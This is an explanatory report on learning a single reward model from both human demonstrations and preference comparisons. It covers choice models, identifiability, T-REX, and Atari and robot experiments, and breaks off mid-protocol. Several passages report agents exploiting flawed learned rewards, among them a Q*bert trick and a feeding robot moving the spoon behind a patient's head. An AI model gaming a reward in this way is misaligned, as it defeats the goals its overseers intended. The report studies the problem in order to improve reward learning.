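# Learning one reward from both demonstrations and preference comparisons

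## Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward they are taken to reveal

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers from human behaviour what an artificial system should try to achieve. An engineer can write down the goal for some tasks, such as winning a game of chess or matching the answer key to a mathematics problem, but for most tasks nobody has a formula for the goal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what formula would suit a household robot or a car in a busy city, and warn that even a goal that looks well defined can lead to unexpected behaviour once a system optimizes it hard. Researchers therefore collect evidence from people and use it to fit a *reward*, a numerical score for behaviour that a system can then learn to raise.

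People commonly supply this evidence as demonstrations or comparisons. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of the task done by a person or another expert, called the *demonstrator*. A *comparison* is a judgment by a person, called the *rater*, about which of two attempts is better. A separate family of methods developed for each. Later work fits a single reward to both, first for Atari games and robots and then for language models.

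### One prompt and two kinds of data

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates demonstrations and comparisons with the same prompt, in which a student asks a language model how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is the prompt together with an expert's answer, which advises a polite apology, a reasonable explanation and a new date for handing the work in. The comparison has two answers to the prompt, and the rater prefers answer A, which is polite, to answer B, which advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

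The system that writes the answers is a *policy*, a probability distribution over actions or responses. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision problem in which only the reward is unknown. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next situation is the same text with that token appended, so the current situation and action fully determine the next situation. For a robot or a game-playing program, the counterpart of a response is a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish, and the formulas below also apply with "trajectory"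 in place of "response".

A *reward model* is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes the prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a number *r(x, y)*. In the example, a good reward model would score A above B, and would also score polite answers above rude ones for prompts that no rater has seen.

Developers can use demonstrations without a reward. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they make the demonstrated responses more probable under the language model by maximizing the average of log π(*y*|*x*) over the demonstrations, where π is the policy. Robotics researchers call this procedure behaviour cloning. Sun and van der Schaar trace it to ALVINN, a 1988 driving system that learned to copy human drivers because nobody could write a formula for good driving.

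The usual recipe for language models uses the two kinds of data one after the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, InstructGPT, which was built from OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first provided demonstrations. SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts produced the starting policy. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The final step was reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues count three steps, but since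 the last two both rely on the comparisons, this report groups them and calls the recipe a *two-stage pipeline*: SFT on demonstrations, then a reward model fitted to comparisons alone and optimized by reinforcement learning.

This sequence worked well in 2022, when raters preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. Zeng and colleagues still present it as the standard process in 2026, though with newer algorithms for the reinforcement-learning step. They make an exception for mathematics and programming, where a checker can often verify the answer and replace the reward model.

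One detail of the last step matters for everything that follows. Reinforcement learning does not simply chase the highest score. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is a *reference policy*, usually the SFT model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over responses that π writes, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The *KL coefficient* λ sets the strength of this penalty. (Many papers write β for it, which invites confusion with a different β that appears shortly.)

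So the demonstrations shape the finished system by supplying its starting point and the anchor that keeps it close to that point, but they are not used to fit the reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that this wastes evidence. The expert who wrote the polite answer could have written a rude one, and the choice reflects the same preference that the rater expressed by picking A. If comparisons are few, they argue, the reward model will be poor, and reinforcement learning will optimize it while evidence that might have corrected it goes unused. Using that evidence requires specifying how a reward gives rise to each kind of data.

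### Two likelihoods

The *likelihood* of a candidate explanation is the probability of the observed data if that explanation is true. Here each candidate explanation is a reward function, and fitting means searching for the one that makes the recorded human choices most probable.

For comparisons nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) \;=\; \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(x,A)-r(x,B)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

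The probability that the rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two rewards and on the *rationality coefficient* β, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow the reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. When β is 1, it is 0.73 if A is one unit better and 0.88 if A is two units better. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and when β is large the rater almost always picks the better answer. Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*).

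The logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from a simple model of how the rater chooses. Suppose the rater perceives each answer's reward with some random error and picks the answer that looks better. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly. The reward model is also easy to fit. For each recorded pair, training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the loser being preferred, so pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect.

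A known weakness of the formula is that any single reward implies consistent rankings, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Zeng and colleagues give a counterexample with three raters, each perfectly consistent. One ranks three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, a second in the order 2, 3, 1, and the third in the order 3, 1, 2. When their judgments are pooled, answer 1 beats answer 2 two times in three, 2 beats 3 two times in three, and 3 beats 1 two times in three. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle. The "human reward" that researchers fit to pooled comparisons is therefore a modelling assumption about a group, even when every member has clear preferences.

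For demonstrations the usual choice is the *Boltzmann* or "noisily rational" model. The probability that an expert writes response *y* is

$$P(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\lambda\big)}$$

The numerator multiplies the reference probability, which is how likely the response would be before the reward has any influence, by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The denominator adds up this product over all possible responses, so that the probabilities sum to one. A small λ concentrates nearly all the probability on the responses with the highest reward, and a large λ keeps the expert close to the reference. So 1/λ plays the same role for demonstrations as β does for comparisons.

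This is also the policy that maximizes the penalized objective in the pipeline's last step, so the same formula describes an optimally trained language model and, by assumption, a human expert. For the human, the penalty can be read as discouraging departures from habit. Zeng and colleagues mention limited capacity to process information as one justification for it in the literature on choice.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the student's prompt has three possible answers: the polite A, the blunt B, and C, which asks for more time without an apology. Their rewards are 2, 0 and 1, their reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and λ is 1. The formula's numerators are then 1.48, 0.50 and 0.82, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.18 and 0.29. The reward makes A the most likely answer instead of the least likely, but an expert of this kind would still write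 B about 18% of the time.

### One choice model behind both

The two formulas are similar because both fit a more general model. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating almost any human behaviour towards a machine as a choice from a set of options *C*, guided imperfectly by one reward. A grounding function ψ maps each option to something the machine could do, because only the machine's behaviour has a reward. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is then proportional to exp(β·*r*(ψ(*c*))).

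A comparison is a choice from a set of two behaviours, the ones the person is shown. A demonstration can be treated as a choice from all the feasible behaviours, even though nobody lists them. Other signals can also be treated as choices, with a little more work. For example, someone who hits a robot's off switch has chosen to have it halt where it is rather than carry on, and the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward.

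Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for the exponential form. Suppose a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. As β goes to infinity, the probabilities reduce to inequalities. A comparison then means only that A scores at least as high as B, and a demonstration means that the demonstrated behaviour scores at least as high as every alternative. The framework is still in common use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reduces several kinds of feedback to inequalities in this way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes the Boltzmann model as the standard account of human choice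 but disputes the custom of holding β fixed.

If the account is right, a demonstration with only two feasible options should be a comparison, and the algebra bears this out, with one condition. Under the Boltzmann model the ratio between the probabilities of A and B does not depend on what else is available, a property that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. One can therefore strike every other response from the menu and keep the ratio. Li and colleagues derive their comparison likelihood by this route. With only A and B left, the demonstration formula becomes

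$$P(A \mid \{A,B\}) \;=\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\lambda}\;+\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

When the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the logarithm is zero and the likelihood reduces to Bradley–Terry with β = 1/λ.

The two formulas disagree when the reference policy favours one answer. In the toy example, the reference probability of A is 0.2 and that of B is 0.5, so the formula with the reference term gives A a probability of 0.75, where Bradley–Terry gives 0.88 for the same rewards. The reference term makes sense for somebody composing an answer, since people tend to write what comes readily to them. It makes less sense for a rater who can see both texts, and the standard reward-model loss omits it. The model of Jeon and colleagues has no reference policy, which amounts to treating every option as equally available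 beforehand. The language-model literature uses one for demonstrations but not for comparisons, so its two likelihoods share a reward but model the person slightly differently.

Two further assumptions are easy to miss. The first is that the researcher knows which options the demonstrator was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues concede that leaving this set implicit is risky because the researcher may guess it wrongly. For example, an expert who wrote a polite answer may never have thought of a better one, in which case the polite answer is no evidence against the better one. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which such mistakes ranged from harmless to severe, depending on their kind. The second assumption is that the demonstrator can choose a whole trajectory in advance. Ghosal and colleagues point out that nobody can do this where the world responds unpredictably, and they model a demonstration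 as a series of choices, one action at a time, each weighed by the reward that the person can expect from there on. This difficulty doesn't arise for text, because appending a token has only one possible result.

### The sum over alternatives

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from demonstrations of good behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them, reversing the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. The idea came from control theory in the 1960s and entered artificial intelligence around 2000. The first methods assumed flawless demonstrators, but the Boltzmann model soon replaced that assumption. Learning a reward has an advantage over copying the demonstrator because the reward also applies in situations the demonstrator never met, where copied behaviour may be useless. Zeng and colleagues cite a classic result that a cloned policy's errors can grow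 with the square of the task's length, because each mistake leads to less familiar situations. They also cite a recent result that this does not happen if training minimizes the SFT loss exactly, so the size of the advantage for language models has to be tested empirically.

The denominator is much harder to compute for a demonstration than for a comparison, because it has one term for every response the expert could have written instead of just two. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of the Llama 3 model as 128,000 tokens, which makes the number of possible 100-token responses roughly 1 followed by 511 zeros. The denominator is still necessary, because a demonstration is evidence about the reward only in relation to the responses the expert passed over. Without it, the way to make the polite answer as probable as possible would be to raise the reward of every response without limit.

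Differentiating the log of the demonstration likelihood shows what a training step has to do:

$$\nabla \log P(y \mid x)\;=\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\nabla r(x,y)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

where π<sub>r</sub> is the Boltzmann policy for the current reward. Each step raises the score of the demonstrated response and lowers the scores of other responses in proportion to how probable the current reward makes them. The impossible sum has turned into an average, and one can estimate an average from samples. Robotics researchers have also approximated the sum by fitting a simple curve around the demonstration. With language models the natural course is to let the model write some responses and use those. But the samples should come from the policy that is best for the current reward, and the reward changes at every step, so the policy has to keep up with it. Much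 of the extra computing cost of learning from demonstrations comes from this chase.

If a single sampled response replaces the average, the update raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers that of the sampled response, as a comparison would. No rater judged this pair, so the researcher is assuming that the demonstration is better. Such a pair is called a *demonstration contrast* below.

### Ways of combining the two

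Once both kinds of data have a likelihood under the same reward, we can combine them by assuming that the observations are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues then multiply the likelihoods, each with its own β, or equivalently add their logarithms. The independence assumption is convenient but may not hold. If the demonstrator and the rater are both biased toward long answers, the product counts their shared bias as two separate pieces of evidence that length is good.

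Few methods carry out the multiplication in full. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish combinations that use one kind of feedback to initialize and another to refine from those that merge several kinds at once. For demonstrations and comparisons the main options are these:

- Demonstrations supply the starting policy, and comparisons alone determine the reward.
- The researcher turns demonstrations into automatic comparisons, by assuming that each one is better than something the system produced.
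- Demonstrations set a prior belief about the reward, which the answers to comparison questions then narrow.
- A network trained on demonstrations supplies the initial weights of the reward model, and comparisons do the rest.
- The reward model's loss on comparisons gains an added term for demonstrations, with a *demonstration weight* w to set its influence.
- Both likelihoods enter one *joint objective*, and the algorithm solves for the policy that each candidate reward implies as it goes.
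- The joint objective drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on both kinds of data.

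## What each kind of data can and cannot tell about the reward

In the toy example, the polite answer A had a reward of 2, the blunt answer B had 0, and C, which made no apology, had 1. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, with a reward of 3, which apologizes, proposes a new date and attaches the unfinished draft. Suppose also that the current policy writes only B and C, and that the expert wrote A without thinking of D.

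If raters compare only responses sampled from the policy, only the comparison between B and C is informative. If raters choose C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 puts C's reward one unit above B's, and further judgments only make the estimate of that difference more precise. The data would look the same whether A had a reward of 2 or −50. These comparisons therefore have narrow *coverage*, the range of behaviours the data are informative about.

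The demonstration extends coverage to A, a response that the policy never produces. Under the Boltzmann model, it is evidence that A has a higher reward than B and C, given how likely each was beforehand. A single demonstration doesn't reveal how much higher. If many experts had answered the prompt, with the probabilities calculated earlier, a researcher could recover the gap by inverting the formula:

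$$r(A)-r(B)=\lambda\left[\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right]=\log\frac{0.53}{0.18}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 2$$

However, the demonstration is misleading about D because the expert never considered it. Fitting the demonstration still lowers D's reward along with the rest, unless the reference policy already makes D very unlikely.

A comparison can correct this. If a rater sees D next to A and prefers D, the fitted reward can score D above the demonstrator's answer, even if the rater couldn't have written D. But someone or something has to write D first, and a policy that writes only B and C won't. Training on A helps here too, because a policy that has learned to write answers like A may sometimes write D, which raters can then compare with its other answers.

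### Putting the scores on one scale

In a comparison graph, each response is a point, and two points are joined if a rater has compared them. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, fix this constant by the usual convention of making the scores sum to zero.

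That convention fixes only one constant. If raters have compared A with D and B with C but nothing across the two pairs, the comparison graph has two disconnected parts, and the scores of A and D can both shift by the same amount without changing the fit. The judgments then show that D beats A and C beats B, but not whether A beats B. The scores share one scale only if the graph is connected, a condition that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) includes in its definition of when the model is identifiable.

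A demonstration of A can supply the missing link, through its likelihood or through demonstration contrasts of A with B and C. Han and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that a finite best estimate exists only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. A always wins in demonstration contrasts, so those pairs alone let the fitted gap grow without limit. Another part of the training has to limit it, such as a penalty on large scores or stopping the fitting early.

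The error also depends on how strongly the comparisons link two items. Han and colleagues treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire, and the main term of their error bound grows with the square root of the resistance between two items. Suppose raters have made 100 judgments of D against A, 100 of B against C, and one of A against B. If each judgment is a one-ohm wire, the resistance between D and C is 0.01 + 1 + 0.01 = 1.02, compared with 0.01 for a pair judged directly 100 times. The error in the reward gap between D and C would be about ten times as large as for that pair, and nearly all of it would come from the single judgment of A against B.

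Raters of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons don't connect answers to different prompts. Reward models can still connect them by scoring responses through features that many prompts share. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) shows that scores built from shared parameters can be identifiable even when the comparison graph is disconnected, if the features vary in the right ways. A model that has learned from other prompts that apologies raise the reward would put A above B without a direct comparison, but that ranking is only as reliable as the features it is based on.

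### Going beyond the demonstrator

SFT reaches its optimum when the policy matches the demonstrator's distribution. In the three-answer example, a perfect copy would write A about half the time and earn an average reward of 1.35. A policy that fully optimized a reward fitted to the same demonstrations would always write A and earn 2. Inferring the reward can therefore remove the demonstrator's lapses, but it gives no reason to prefer D.

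This ceiling is lower for one demonstrator than for a crowd. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to imitate chess transcripts and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in its data when sampled at low temperature, which means choosing the likeliest move more often than the players did. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the explanation by simulating 100 experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent mistakes. A model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly at low temperature, but its accuracy stayed near that of a single expert at ordinary temperature. Because the experts' mistakes are spread across different wrong answers, the right answer is usually the most common, and choosing the likeliest answer works like taking a vote. This doesn't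 correct a misconception that all the demonstrators share.

Comparisons are not limited by the demonstrator's skill, since the rater only has to recognize a better attempt. In the Atari experiments of the next section, some agents trained on both kinds of data beat their demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) showed in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that demonstrations alone can also produce an agent that outperforms the best of them, if somebody ranks them. Their method is called T-REX.

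T-REX starts from a set of attempts ordered from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each situation, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains it to give a larger total to the higher-ranked of two attempts. Reinforcement learning then maximizes this reward without further human input. The researchers hope that whatever improves from the worst attempt to the best, such as distance travelled, can improve further. Twelve attempts make only 66 pairs, so for most Atari games they cut the recordings into 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled each pair by the ranks of the attempts the clips came from. They also hid the score and the number of lives from the network.

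The Atari demonstrations came from a reinforcement-learning agent saved at 12 stages of its training, and they were ranked by their true game scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and scored more than twice as high in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, and 587 in Enduro, compared with 84. An imitation method given the same recordings did worse than the average demonstration in every game. The T-REX scores are the best averages from three training runs, which favours T-REX in these comparisons.

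High scores did not always mean the learned reward was right. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800, but its reward predicted the quality of unseen play poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones. In Hero, the agent scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

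The gains were smaller with human data. Crowdworkers' majority labels matched the true order for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and with their rankings T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. With recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

A follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, gives a condition under which extrapolation must succeed, for rewards that are nearly a weighted sum of known features:

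$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator's average total reward falls short of the best possible. On the right, ε<sub>Φ</sub> measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from the optimal policy's, ‖ε‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the reward error is multiplied by 200. The condition is therefore easier to meet the worse the demonstrator is. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a method may still succeed when the condition isn't met.

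The same paper's method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the resulting attempts on the assumption that noisier ones are worse. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimates from the data how performance falls as noise rises, instead of assuming only that it falls, and reports an average improvement of 87.5% over D-REX on three robotics tasks.

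Tien, He and colleagues (2022) later found a serious limit to extrapolation. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. The models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons correctly, but policies that optimized them succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a patient and 1% at scratching an itch. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%, 99% and 97% of attempts, respectively.

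The learned rewards scored these bad policies above the good ones, so the reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward that direction of movement instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot learned to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. Held-out comparisons from the same source could not reveal the error because they had the same gap in coverage. Tien and colleagues recommend more varied data and repeated queries during training, so that raters see the behaviour that optimization produces.

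### What unlimited data leaves undetermined

Even with complete coverage, more data of the same kind would not fully determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged, assuming infinite data and people who behave exactly as modelled.

One such change is *potential shaping*. Give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* to

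$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

A robot might gain five points on entering the kitchen and lose five on leaving it. Apart from the discount, the gains and losses cancel along the way, and no action becomes better or worse relative to the others. Another change arises when an action has uncertain results. Reward can then move from one possible outcome to another, provided that the action's average reward stays the same. The results of Skalse and colleagues for demonstrations and comparisons come to this:

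| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a flawless expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the situations visited; the reward is almost free elsewhere |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann expert | Potential shaping, reward moved between outcomes of one action, and steps nobody can reach |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories by a Boltzmann rater | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting point, and steps nobody can reach |
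| Comparisons of whole trajectories by a flawless rater | At least the items in the row above, and also the scale |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length by a Boltzmann rater | Only steps that cannot happen |

Comparisons from a noisy rater reveal more about the reward than comparisons from a flawless one. A flawless rater always picks the option with the higher reward, whether the gap is one unit or ten. A Boltzmann rater picks it more often when the gap is larger, so the frequency of the choices measures the gap if β is known. Comparisons determine only the product β*r*, and demonstrations determine only *r*/λ. When β and λ are both unknown, combining the two sources shows how reliable the rater is relative to the demonstrator, but doesn't determine the overall scale of the reward.

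The last row of the table also overstates what the usual comparisons can reveal about the reward, because it allows a rater to compare a single step with no step at all. Researchers usually compare fragments of the same length, so a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out. That constant can matter a great deal in a task that may end early, since it determines whether lasting longer is good or bad. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) added 50 simulated comparisons chosen to address this ambiguity, and the learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

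Language is a simpler case because it has no uncertain outcomes to move reward between. Shaping can still move reward from one token to another, but without discounting, it changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. If β, λ and the reference policy are known, unlimited demonstrations and unlimited comparisons within each prompt therefore each determine the reward of every response up to one constant per prompt, so neither source would add anything to the other. The unknown constant doesn't change which policy is best.

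Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity about the reward whenever each source rules out some rewards that the other allows. They also observe that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment. According to their results, a Boltzmann rater's comparisons of whole trajectories determine everything about the reward that a Boltzmann demonstrator's behavior could. Demonstrations add information about the reward's scale if the rater makes no errors, and comparisons remove some of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave when the environment is stochastic. For language models, though, the main reasons to combine the two are that data is finite and coverage is incomplete.

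*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) represents each piece of feedback as the set of rewards consistent with it, and combines feedback by keeping the rewards common to all the sets. In the four-answer example, a flawless demonstrator who writes A limits the set to rewards in which no answer scores higher than A. If a rater then strictly prefers D to A, no reward is consistent with both. To learn that D is better than A, the researcher has to allow for an imperfect demonstrator, for instance by assuming only that A scores within one unit of the best answer. D can then score up to one unit higher than A.

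Most methods pick one of the remaining rewards and optimize it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli would instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the remaining rewards. That loss also indicates whether the feedback is good enough for the task.

### Effort, and the strength of a preference

Researchers generally consider comparisons easier to collect than demonstrations. Tien and colleagues attribute this to raters not needing expert skill at the task. That doesn't show that comparisons take less time, since reading two long answers carefully may also take a while.

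A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can provide at most one bit of information. Brown and colleagues show that if each comparison cuts the space of possible feature weights at random, it halves the remaining volume on average, and ten comparisons remove 99.9% of it. Real comparisons usually remove less, because raters make mistakes and pairs overlap in what they test. A demonstration provides evidence against many alternatives at once, but much of its text reflects the writer's habits, and it doesn't rank those alternatives. Brown and colleagues prove that a reward can explain an expert perfectly while giving equal scores to two other policies, one far worse than the other.

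An individual comparison records which of two responses a rater prefers, but not how strongly. If raters choose with Boltzmann noise, the strength could be estimated from how often each response wins when the same pair is judged many times, but large datasets often contain each pair only once. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) proves that no algorithm that uses order alone can reliably find the model people would most prefer. For example, one model might correct a factual error on one prompt while another improves the style on a different prompt, and counting wins would treat these improvements as equal. Whitfill collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for a better response, and found that training with these judgments beat training on order alone on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

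Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, try to recover strength from information that a dataset may already contain. A quick choice often indicates a strong preference, for example, though some raters are quick about everything. Their method therefore groups the comparisons, typically by rater, and sorts each group from the apparently strongest preference to the weakest. Let *s<sub>j</sub>* be the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected response in the comparison at place *j*. The model gives the observed order of *k* comparisons the probability

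$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}$$

Maximizing this formula makes the gaps larger for comparisons nearer the top. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary last entry with a gap of zero, which pushes every real gap above zero. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

On simulated data with response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The results on real text were mixed. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, and tested them on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2. Response times did not help, possibly because the raters also had to answer other questions during the timed period. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which could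 be due to chance. Using agreement among the four raters worked best, raising the score by 3 points and matching the standard method's benchmark performance with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring that agreement required four people to judge every pair, so using fewer pairs may not reduce human effort.

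## Demonstrations as a starting policy and as automatic comparisons in Atari games

Atari games suit the study of reward learning because each game keeps a score. Researchers can hide the score during training and use it afterwards to check what the agent, the program that plays, has learned. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games this way, using demonstrations by an expert player and comparisons between short clips of the agent's own play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had trained agents on comparisons alone.

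### Learning from comparisons alone

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent starts by playing at random. A rater watches two clips of its play, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, declares a tie or marks the pair as impossible to judge. The answers train a reward model, which provides the reward for reinforcement learning. Labelling, training the reward model and playing all continue at the same time, so the rater keeps seeing the agent's latest behaviour.

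Raters needed only three to five seconds per pair. Simulated robots trained on 700 human labels performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900 labels, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no existing reward function. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels per game, agents improved in most of the seven games, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level. In Enduro, a car race, human labels worked better than the true score. A new agent learns little from the score because random driving rarely overtakes another car, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

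Results were poor when Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start of training. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win them, and kept the ball in play indefinitely. All the clips came from early play, so they covered too narrow a range of situations.

Collecting labels throughout training solves this problem only if the agent reaches something worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, points are so rare that a random player almost never scores, and most pairs of clips are uninformative. Ibarz and colleagues add that comparisons are slow because a rater provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour. They expected demonstrations to help with both problems, because an expert can lead the agent to the parts of the game that matter.

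### Two routes into the training

The demonstrations came from an expert game tester, who played each game three to nine times. At 15 steps per second, the recordings total about 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 minutes for Q\*bert. They influence the agent's policy and, in some experiments, the reward model.

The policy route follows Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, who call their method DQfD. The agent learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, an estimate of the total future reward after taking that action. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next situation. This can fail on demonstrations alone, because the expert never tried most of the actions, and their estimates have no data behind them. If one of these estimates happens to be high, the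 error spreads back to earlier situations. DQfD therefore adds a *margin loss*:

$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

Here *a<sub>E</sub>* is the expert's action, and ℓ is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other action. Ibarz and colleagues use a margin of 1. If the expert's action has a value of 3 and the best alternative has a value of 2.5, the loss is (2.5 + 1) − 3 = 0.5, and training reduces the loss until the expert's action leads by at least 1.

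The agent trains on this loss before it starts to play and throughout later training. The replay buffer, which stores past steps for the agent to learn from, holds the agent's latest million steps and permanently keeps every demonstration. A priority bonus makes the agent revisit demonstrations more often. None of this changes the reward model. The margin loss pushes the agent towards the expert's action even where the learned reward favours another.

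Hester and colleagues trained their agents on the true score. Ibarz and colleagues replaced it with the reward model's output, which they recomputed each time the agent drew a step from the replay buffer, so that old experience was always scored by the latest reward model.

Demonstrations influence the reward model through automatic comparisons. For every clip in the initial pairs, the program draws a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration clip as better. The 500 initial pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this adds 1,000 pairs without any work by the rater. Later methods also use such demonstration contrasts for language models. The automatic pairs have no explicit weight, so their influence depends on how many other pairs there are. They make up two thirds of the data when the reward model first trains, but only about 13% at the end, when the rater has supplied 6,800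 labels.

### The training protocol

With the full number of labels, training runs as follows:

1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and returns small random values, which act as mild noise.
2. The agent plays, and the program cuts 500 random pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
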